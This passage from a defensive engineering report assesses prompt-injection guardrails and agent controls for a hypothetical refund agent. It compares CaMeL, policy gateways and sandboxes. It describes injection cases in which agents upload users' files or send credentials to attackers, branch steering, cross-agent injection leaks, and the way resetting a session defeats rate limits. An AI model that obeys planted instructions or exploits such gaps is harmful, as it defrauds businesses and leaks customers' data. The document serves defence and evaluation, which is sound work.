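The judge may also miss the same harmful content as the filter. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, describes the extreme case, where a defence uses the same judge internally and rejects whatever the judge flags as harmful. That defence would get a perfect score however much harm it let through. A company that tests one provider's filter should therefore not use that provider's own safety classifier as the judge.

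### Harmless traffic at the same threshold

A vendor could accurately report a guardrail's detection rate at a strict setting and its false positive rate at a lenient one. A company deploying the guardrail should measure both rates at the threshold it will use.

Measuring the false positive rate is the easiest part of the test. The company replays a month of its own email, and people need to read only the messages that the filter blocks. If it blocks 50 of 10,000 harmless emails, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 0.4% to 0.7%. A sample of 300 harmless emails with no blocks is much weaker evidence, because by the 3/n rule the rate could still be as high as 1%. For an agent, the replay has to include the customer records and attachments that it reads. The team should also compare how many tasks the agent finishes, and how quickly, with the filter on and off.

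The team also has to check that the filter ran. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing software, warns that a normal answer from Gemini doesn't prove that Model Armor inspected it, because the connection can fail open and let traffic through unchecked. The guide advises treating partial, failed and skipped checks as unknown results rather than clean ones. Otherwise, an outage during the test would lower both the measured false positive rate and the measured detection rate.

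### Testing again after an update

Running saved attacks every night can reveal unannounced updates, which Rando and colleagues say are common with closed systems. The company should first run the test several times on an unchanged system, because models' answers vary somewhat at random and a change from 20 missed attacks to 23 may be due to chance.

Better scores on saved attacks don't show that adaptive attackers will have a harder time. The version of Claude that CAISI attacked was much more robust than its predecessor to older attacks, but CAISI's new attacks still succeeded 81% of the time. Testing an update therefore requires searching for new attacks as well as rerunning the saved ones. The refund company might reasonably run saved attacks every night, search for new ones every quarter and after each announced update, and have skilled people attack the agent once a year or whenever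 it gets a tool that can do more damage.

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers set requirements before they gather evidence, and plan from the start how they will reassess their safeguards. The refund company should likewise decide in advance which result would make it suspend automatic refunds, because it will be harder to agree on a limit once the agent is saving money.

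### Getting permission

Testing a guardrail means sending hostile text to the companies that run the filter and the model, and either may mistake the tester for an attacker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out closed commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests for judgement often led to account suspensions. Young found that the terms of commercial guardrails may also restrict such tests. Nasr and colleagues told the providers used in their human study about its purpose and scope.

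A customer should do the same and get written permission that covers the dates, the volume and the kinds of attack. It should use a separate account, so that a suspension doesn't shut down the real refund agent. Tests of payment fraud are easier to justify than tests of weapons questions, because the hostile emails only have to ask for fake money. The customer should ask whether the provider will use the attacks to improve its filter. That would help everyone, but the attacks would no longer count as unseen in later tests.

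### How current practice compares

The pieces of this procedure exist, but nobody seems to combine them for cloud guardrails:

| Practice | What it does well | What the refund company would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as released | Counts completed harmful actions in a simulated workplace | Adaptive attacks and repeated attempts |
| CAISI's extension of AgentDojo | New attacks, held-back tasks, 25 attempts, results by harm | A comparison with and without a cloud filter |
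| UK AISI's safeguard tests | Skilled attackers, with effort as the measure | Results for payment fraud through a rented filter |
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Automated attacks on the customer's own agent, with simulated tools | Skilled people, and an outside check on the tool's own evaluators |
| Promptfoo's guide to Model Armor | Harmless prompts, comparison of settings, repeatable tests | Completed harms, since it mainly grades whether the filter raised a flag |

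Microsoft (2025) launched the current version of its tool as a preview. It offers more than 20 attack strategies, plants injections in simulated tool results, and lets customers define forbidden actions, such as certain payments. A person has to confirm that list before the test runs, and customers can schedule repeat runs. The tool covers much of the automated stage, and a Microsoft customer should probably use it. But its check for leaked data looks for any text in a sensitive format, so an account number that the model made up counts as a leak. The company would have to check those results against its planted customer.

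Official guidance has focused on easier problems. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft for automated benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published through Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), another NIST draft helps organisations build their own tests in four stages. A company could probably fit the procedure above into that framework, but it would still have to decide how hard its test attackers should try.

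### Who should pay for the test?

Most customers can't afford all of this, and a small shop wouldn't know whom to hire. A yearly test by ten skilled people, each working for a week at $100 an hour, would cost $40,000. That is more than three times the $12,000 a year the refund company is willing to lose to fraudulent refunds.

But thousands of customers rent the same filter, and there is no reason for each of them to repeat the expensive part. Spread over 1,000 customers, the same test costs $40 each. Providers could run it and publish, for each version of a filter:

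- curves of success against budget for payments, data theft and other common harms, with and without the filter, on a few popular models;
- how many people attacked it, for how long, and what they could see;
- false positive rates at the same threshold on several kinds of ordinary traffic;
- how often the filter failed to run.

Test results can be published without revealing a working attack. They would tell fraudsters roughly how much effort an attack takes, but fraudsters can already find that out by paying for access to the filter. Independent testing would be more useful than a provider's own, because a provider can choose weak attackers for its tests and has a commercial reason to withhold the result if its filter can be bypassed after 20 queries.

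One precedent for a shared test is the Gray Swan competition that supplied Anthropic's newer injection benchmark. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that some attacks succeeded against every model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all helped design the competition, so rival companies can evidently agree on a shared test. It compared models, but an organiser could compare guardrails in the same way by putting Bedrock Guardrails, Prompt Shields and Model Armor in front of a single model.

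CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. If filters behave similarly, which nobody has shown, testers could save effort by concentrating on the strongest filter and replaying the successful attacks against the rest. A weaker filter might still need its own search for attacks, since replayed attacks only give a lower bound on how vulnerable it is.

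NIST has also begun testing models on data that their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Keeping test attacks secret would be harder with a cloud guardrail, because the tester has to send every attack to the provider's servers. An independent tester would need a new set of attacks for each round, or an agreement that the provider won't train on the old set.

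With published results of this kind, a small customer could do the rest of the testing in a few days. It would check that the filter runs on everything the agent reads, replay its own email to count false positives, and keep a set of saved attacks to run after each update.

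## Which controls should carry the load, and when is a guardrail enough?

With better tests, the refund company would learn how often attacks on its agent succeed. The cost of each successful attack depends on what the agent can do, which is often easier to change than the filter.

A "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for that. An injection can then do whatever harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the refund company, that would mean giving a fraudster the payment screen and the customer database.

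### Shrinking what a deceived agent can do

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because the agent's job changes with each message. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, an idea from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A customer may see their own orders and request refunds on them, so the refund agent should be able to do only that while it handles the customer's email. The company's software could identify the customer and give the agent a temporary login limited to that customer's records.

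This works well when one person wrote all the text. But the Bunq assistant had to show a customer their transactions, which included a description written by a stranger. Under a strict reading of the rule, the assistant would lose access to the account as soon as it read the description. Such an assistant needs a way to keep the stranger's text apart from its tools.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together put an agent at risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The refund agent has all three, and it has to read email. But the company can restrict the private data to one customer's records and allow replies only to the address on the order. Payment fraud needs separate limits, because a fraudster who wants a refund doesn't need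 to get any data out.

Limits on where data can go have to be specific. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can't run without contacting Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic put them on the sandbox's approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox worked as designed, but it allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

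Logs are useful mainly before an attack succeeds. David C suggests recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and investigating calls that fail, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack. Anthropic points out that once an injection has worked, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The company can still limit the damage if it can reverse the action. For example, it could hold refunds until the next morning and cancel suspicious ones, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's address.

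### Rules checked outside the agent

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that companies should treat the model as an untrusted actor and check each tool call before it runs. AWS sells a service that does this, which became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

The Policy feature in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools and blocks every call by default. Customers write rules in Cedar, an open-source language, to permit some calls and forbid others. If two rules conflict, the one that forbids the call applies. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the rules would never allow. In *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Jinno (2025), a developer, tested the preview with a refund limit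 of $1,000. The gateway allowed a $500 refund and rejected one for $2,000.

A rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. Some facts come from the user's signed login, which the model can't alter, and others come from the tool call, which the model writes. A fixed limit on the amount is still safe, because the tool pays the amount the gateway checked. But one of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order and takes the order date from the tool call. If an email causes the agent to enter last week's date for an old order, the refund passes. As with the refund limit, the payment code should look up the order rather than rely on the tool call.

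Cedar also evaluates each request separately (InfoQ, 2026), so it can limit the size of one refund but can't detect that the refund is the twentieth that day. Rules in Dogwood, a newer AWS language, can refer to earlier events. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* blocks a transfer if it brings the total within five minutes to $3,000 or more, so two transfers of $1,000 go through and a third is blocked.

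However, Dogwood counts only within a single session, and the caller chooses the session's ID. Starting a new session resets the count, so AWS warns that its similar limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller". If the refund agent opens a new session for every email, the limits would never add up refunds from different emails. A daily maximum belongs in the payment system, which processes all the refunds.

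In another AWS example, an agent can send money only to an account it looked up earlier in the session. This stops transfers to an account number the model invented, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who gets the agent to look up the attacker's account first.

Rules can also use a guardrail's score, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The refund company might pay small refunds automatically when the prompt-attack score is low and send the others to a person. The rule would be deterministic, but the score would depend on a classifier, so the company would also need a fixed maximum for automatic refunds.

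People also make mistakes when they write rules. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that applies only to customers who are both Gold and Platinum members, which nobody can be, and a discount rule for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. AWS's analysis tool uses mathematical proofs to find errors like these, and can show that an edit that looks stricter permits more. It can't detect that someone typed $10,000 when they meant $1,000.

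The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, and customers can run it in a log-only mode that blocks nothing. The filters have similar gaps, but a fraudster can't get past a correct $1,000 limit by rewording an email.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Permissions limit the damage from a bad plan. CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is designed to prevent outside text from changing the plan at all. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

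CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside text. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, which fixes the tools to call and the order in which to call them.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program.
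3. When the plan needs information from an email or web page, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, such as a name or an amount. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies and either allows or refuses the call.

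Suppose a user wants to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address, and send the message. If an attacker has posted an instruction in the channel to delete files, the instruction has no effect because the plan contains no step that deletes files.

The attacker could still post a false address for Bob. The quarantined model might return it, and the plan would send the message to the attacker. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address came from the same channel, so the policy would block the harmless message too.

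### What CaMeL costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured this trade-off on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are closer to the refund agent's job than most tests. They ran CaMeL on two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, with its policies switched off and then on:

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 |
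| Policies on | 38% with both models | 0 of 588 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The test used only 16 different tasks, so the 38% has a margin of error of about 27 points either way. CaMeL showed a similar loss in a simulated office chat, where it completed 7 of 21 tasks with policies on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for the original system across all of AgentDojo, so the loss evidently depends a lot on the tasks and policies.

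Even without policies, the design defeats many attacks. Garby and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of their pairings of task and attack, the plan would normally contain no step the attacker could use. If the user only wants a summary of transactions, the plan has no payment step. CaMeL would therefore have kept an assistant like Bunq's from sending money, but a phishing message could still have appeared in the summary. For this reason, Tallam and Miller recommend checking the agent's output, a task suited to a filter.

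The design fails more fundamentally on one banking task, where the user tells the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it lists, and the attacker has changed the file. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and the other came from a quirk in the scoring. CaMeL's developers considered the file attack outside the system's scope.

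The refund company could easily make the same mistake. If it tells the agent to do what each email asks, CaMeL offers little protection. Telling the agent to refund an order if it qualifies is much safer. The plan then extracts an order number, looks up the order, checks the conditions and pays the amount recorded in the database. A hostile email can change the order number or the stated reason, but can't add a payment to somebody else.

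A policy against paying on the basis of untrusted data would still block every refund, since the order number comes from the email, so the company would have to make an exception for it. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, makes such exceptions by approving particular uses of untrusted data in its plan, before it reads any. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a version of the file task. These are good results, but they come from tests with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, not from someone trying to break Randori.

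Using two models also roughly doubles the number of model calls. Tallam and Miller estimated that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds with the models of the time. They warned that a large company with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent policies that nobody maintains.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the software that tracks the labels, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which it fails to label a value correctly. For example, a plan might change a value only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret if the change happens but not if it doesn't, although the unchanged value reveals just as much about the balance. Randori's interpreter has computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak. Programmers can find and fix errors in the tracking software, but they can't do the same for a model's tendency to follow the wrong text.

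### What has followed CaMeL

Companies increasingly split a job between several agents, and CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to these systems. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL. The database agent and the coordinator both handled an instruction planted in the database as data. The coordinator then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

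Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent plans without seeing the data. They tested it on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each:

| | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% |

The average combines very different results across models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5, so they were probably too old or too simple to test the newer model. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. If this pattern continues, the design will lower completion rates less as models improve. However, Peters-Gill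 and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies, the part of the design that caused the largest losses in the banking tests.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, because the privileged model has to plan for screens it hasn't seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write plans with about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo, to cover events such as pop-ups and failed clicks. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

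Attackers can influence which branch of such a plan the agent takes, though they can't add steps. For example, an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A refund plan with a branch such as "if the parcel arrived damaged, pay in full" has the same weakness, because the customer supplies the evidence.

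Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before it runs. A company can require, for example, that approval come before a certain action, and a program then examines every path through the plan. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can write a better plan before any tool runs.

For a repetitive job like refunds, a programmer could write the plan once and use the model only to read emails and draft replies. Most refund requests follow the same few steps, so the company would lose little flexibility and would get most of CaMeL's protection without writing a new plan for each request. AWS objects that a fixed workflow defeats the purpose of using a model to run the agent, which is a fair objection for an assistant with varied tasks.

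### Approval and containment at Anthropic

Many companies would rather have a person approve risky actions. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's machine, and found that users approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic reports that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

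Anthropic put its agent in a sandbox that blocks network access by default and allows changes only in the project's folder. The agent can mostly work within those limits without asking for permission, and permission requests fell by 84%. A classifier can also approve actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic treats it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

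In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

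Anthropic relies more on the user's judgement in Claude Code than in Claude Cowork. Developers can read the commands that Claude Code wants to run, but most office workers can't, so Claude Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine.

Containment has its own problems. Security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't see inside the virtual machine. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, which let an attacker's code run before the user was asked. In the incidents Anthropic describes, the standard isolation software held up, and the failures came from parts Anthropic had built itself. The account is fairly credible because it includes so many of Anthropic's own mistakes, though the company has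 an interest in presenting its products as safe.

The refund company should therefore reserve staff approval for a small number of large refunds, so that staff have time to think about each. Staff should see the order and the amount as recorded in the payment system, because a deceived agent may write a misleading summary.

### Is a 95% filter worth having?

Willison criticizes guardrail products most strongly. He is "deeply suspicious" of vendors that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade" (Willison). David C is milder, telling buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how they reduce it. In his view, safeguards that don't rely on a model should come before attempts to keep hostile text from reaching the model.

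Companies that sell filters mostly agree that other controls should come first. AWS wants a deterministic check outside the agent, Microsoft prefers hard guarantees where they exist, and Anthropic recommends designing the environment before the model's defences. They still consider filters useful as an additional layer. Anthropic scans tool results as they arrive because an attack may leave no sign afterwards. Filters also stop careless attackers with little effort, and the attempts they flag can warn a company that someone is practising an attack. But the model and the filter don't count as two independent layers, because NIST warns that both may fail in the same cases.

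Whether a filter that stops 95% of attacks is good enough depends on how much damage the other 5% can do. The refund agent receives 200 attacks a month, so the filter would miss 10, and if the model obeyed 30% of those, three would succeed. At $10,000 per refund, the company would lose $30,000 a month. If the payment code limited each refund to the price of a $149 order, it would lose $447. The company was willing to lose $1,000, so the same filter is far too weak in the first case and good enough in the second.

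### The refund agent, with and without limits

In the first design, the guardrail is the only protection apart from the model's own refusals. The agent can pay any amount to any account, read every customer's records and email anyone. The filter misses 10% of attacks, as in the original example, and the refund account holds $250,000. (This figure and the limits below are invented.)

In the second design, the guardrail and the model are the same, but the company adds these limits:

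- For each email, the agent's login opens only the records of the customer on the order.
- The payment code looks up the order, refunds it no more than once and pays only to the original card.
- Refunds above $200 wait for a member of staff.
- Automatic refunds stop for the day when they reach $20,000, compared with about $15,000 on a normal day.
- Payments leave the next morning, so that staff can cancel them.
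- Replies go only to the email address on the order.

In an ordinary month, six of the 200 hostile emails succeed, across five different frauds. The first design pays $10,000 for each of the six emails, while the second refunds only five $149 orders because it won't refund the same order twice.

| | Guardrail alone | Guardrail and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent refunds in an ordinary month | $60,000 | $745 |
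| Largest automatic payment from one hostile email | $250,000 | $200 |
| Most data exposed by one hostile email | The whole customer database, at a cost of about $1 million | One customer's records, sent to that customer |
| Worst loss in one day | $1.25 million | $20,000 |
| Cost of a rude reply | $50 | $50 |

The worst loss with the guardrail alone is therefore $1.25 million, and a single email could cause it. A better filter would let such an email through less often, but the loss would be just as large. With the limits, the worst loss from automatic refunds is $20,000 a day. Fraudsters would need at least 100 real orders to reach it, and staff would have to miss the problem the next morning.

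The guardrail is still useful in the second design. If the filter caught nothing and the model followed the instructions in every hostile email, all 20 of the month's frauds would succeed and cost $2,980, nearly three times what the company will accept. The filter and the model's refusals together reduce that loss to $745.

These protections make every honest customer wait a day for their money. They also take staff time. If 5% of the 10,000 monthly emails concern refunds above $200, staff have 500 to review, which takes 25 hours a month at three minutes each. On a busy day after a faulty delivery, the $20,000 limit would also delay legitimate refunds. The delays and extra work seem minor next to a possible loss of $1.25 million, but a company with less money at risk might choose looser limits.

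The figures hold only if the payment code works correctly and neither the agent nor an intruder can change it. Staff could also approve a large fraudulent refund by mistake.

### Harms that no permission rule covers

None of the limits made a rude reply less likely or less harmful. Willison and the analyst Kate Holterhoff discuss in a RedMonk interview how often people confuse moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, with security, which keeps an attack from triggering harmful actions. Guardrails are much better suited to moderation, because the evidence of harm is in the text.

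Content moderation is the clearest case where a guardrail is enough. To remove abuse, a forum has to judge what each post means, and with thousands of posts an hour, it has to use a classifier for most of those judgements. The forum can restore posts that the classifier removes by mistake, and readers can report abuse that it misses.

A company that mainly wants to protect its brand could use a stricter design, which Willison summarises from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), where the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. For example, a shop's model could pick from 200 prepared replies. It would never insult anyone, but it might choose the wrong reply, and customers with unusual problems would get little help. Most shops will probably prefer free text with a filter and accept an occasional embarrassment. That is probably also the better choice for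 low-stakes chat, such as a museum guide that answers questions about paintings and has no access to private data or tools.

Some text is dangerous in itself, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement to someone considering suicide. The harm can be severe and permanent, and no spending limit or access rule applies, so model developers have to rely on alignment training and filters. Anthropic's weapons classifiers show that a specialised filter can make attacks much harder, but a general-purpose guardrail that a customer rents may not be as strong. The customer can reduce the risk by limiting who can use the system, having people review flagged conversations, or not offering open-ended chat.

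Tallam and Miller suggest sorting an agent's actions into three tiers. Read-only actions on open data need a basic check, changes within the user's own files may need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions need full checks and strong approval. The table below applies the same idea to whole use cases instead of single actions, and includes harms from text.

| Severity of harm | Can the company undo it? | Examples | What should carry the load | Role of the guardrail |
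|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Forum moderation; drafts that staff read before sending | The guardrail, with appeals or corrections | Main control |
| Low | No | Public chat without private data or tools; brand protection | The guardrail, or prepared replies | Main control |
| Moderate | Yes | Small refunds, bookings, changes to a calendar | Caps, a waiting period, logs and cancellation | Reduces the number of mistakes to correct |
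| Moderate | No | Replies that contain one customer's data | Access to one customer's records; fixed recipients | Extra layer |
| High | Yes, if someone notices in time | Large payments with a waiting period; bulk changes to records with backups | Approval by a person, caps, tested backups | Extra layer and early warning |
| High | No | Instant large transfers; access to a whole customer database or secret keys | No such access for an agent that reads outsiders' text | Extra layer only |
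| High, from the text itself | No | Weapons instructions; advice to people at risk of suicide | Alignment training and a specialised guardrail that skilled attackers have tested; limits on who can use the system | Main control together with training, for lack of a suitable rule |
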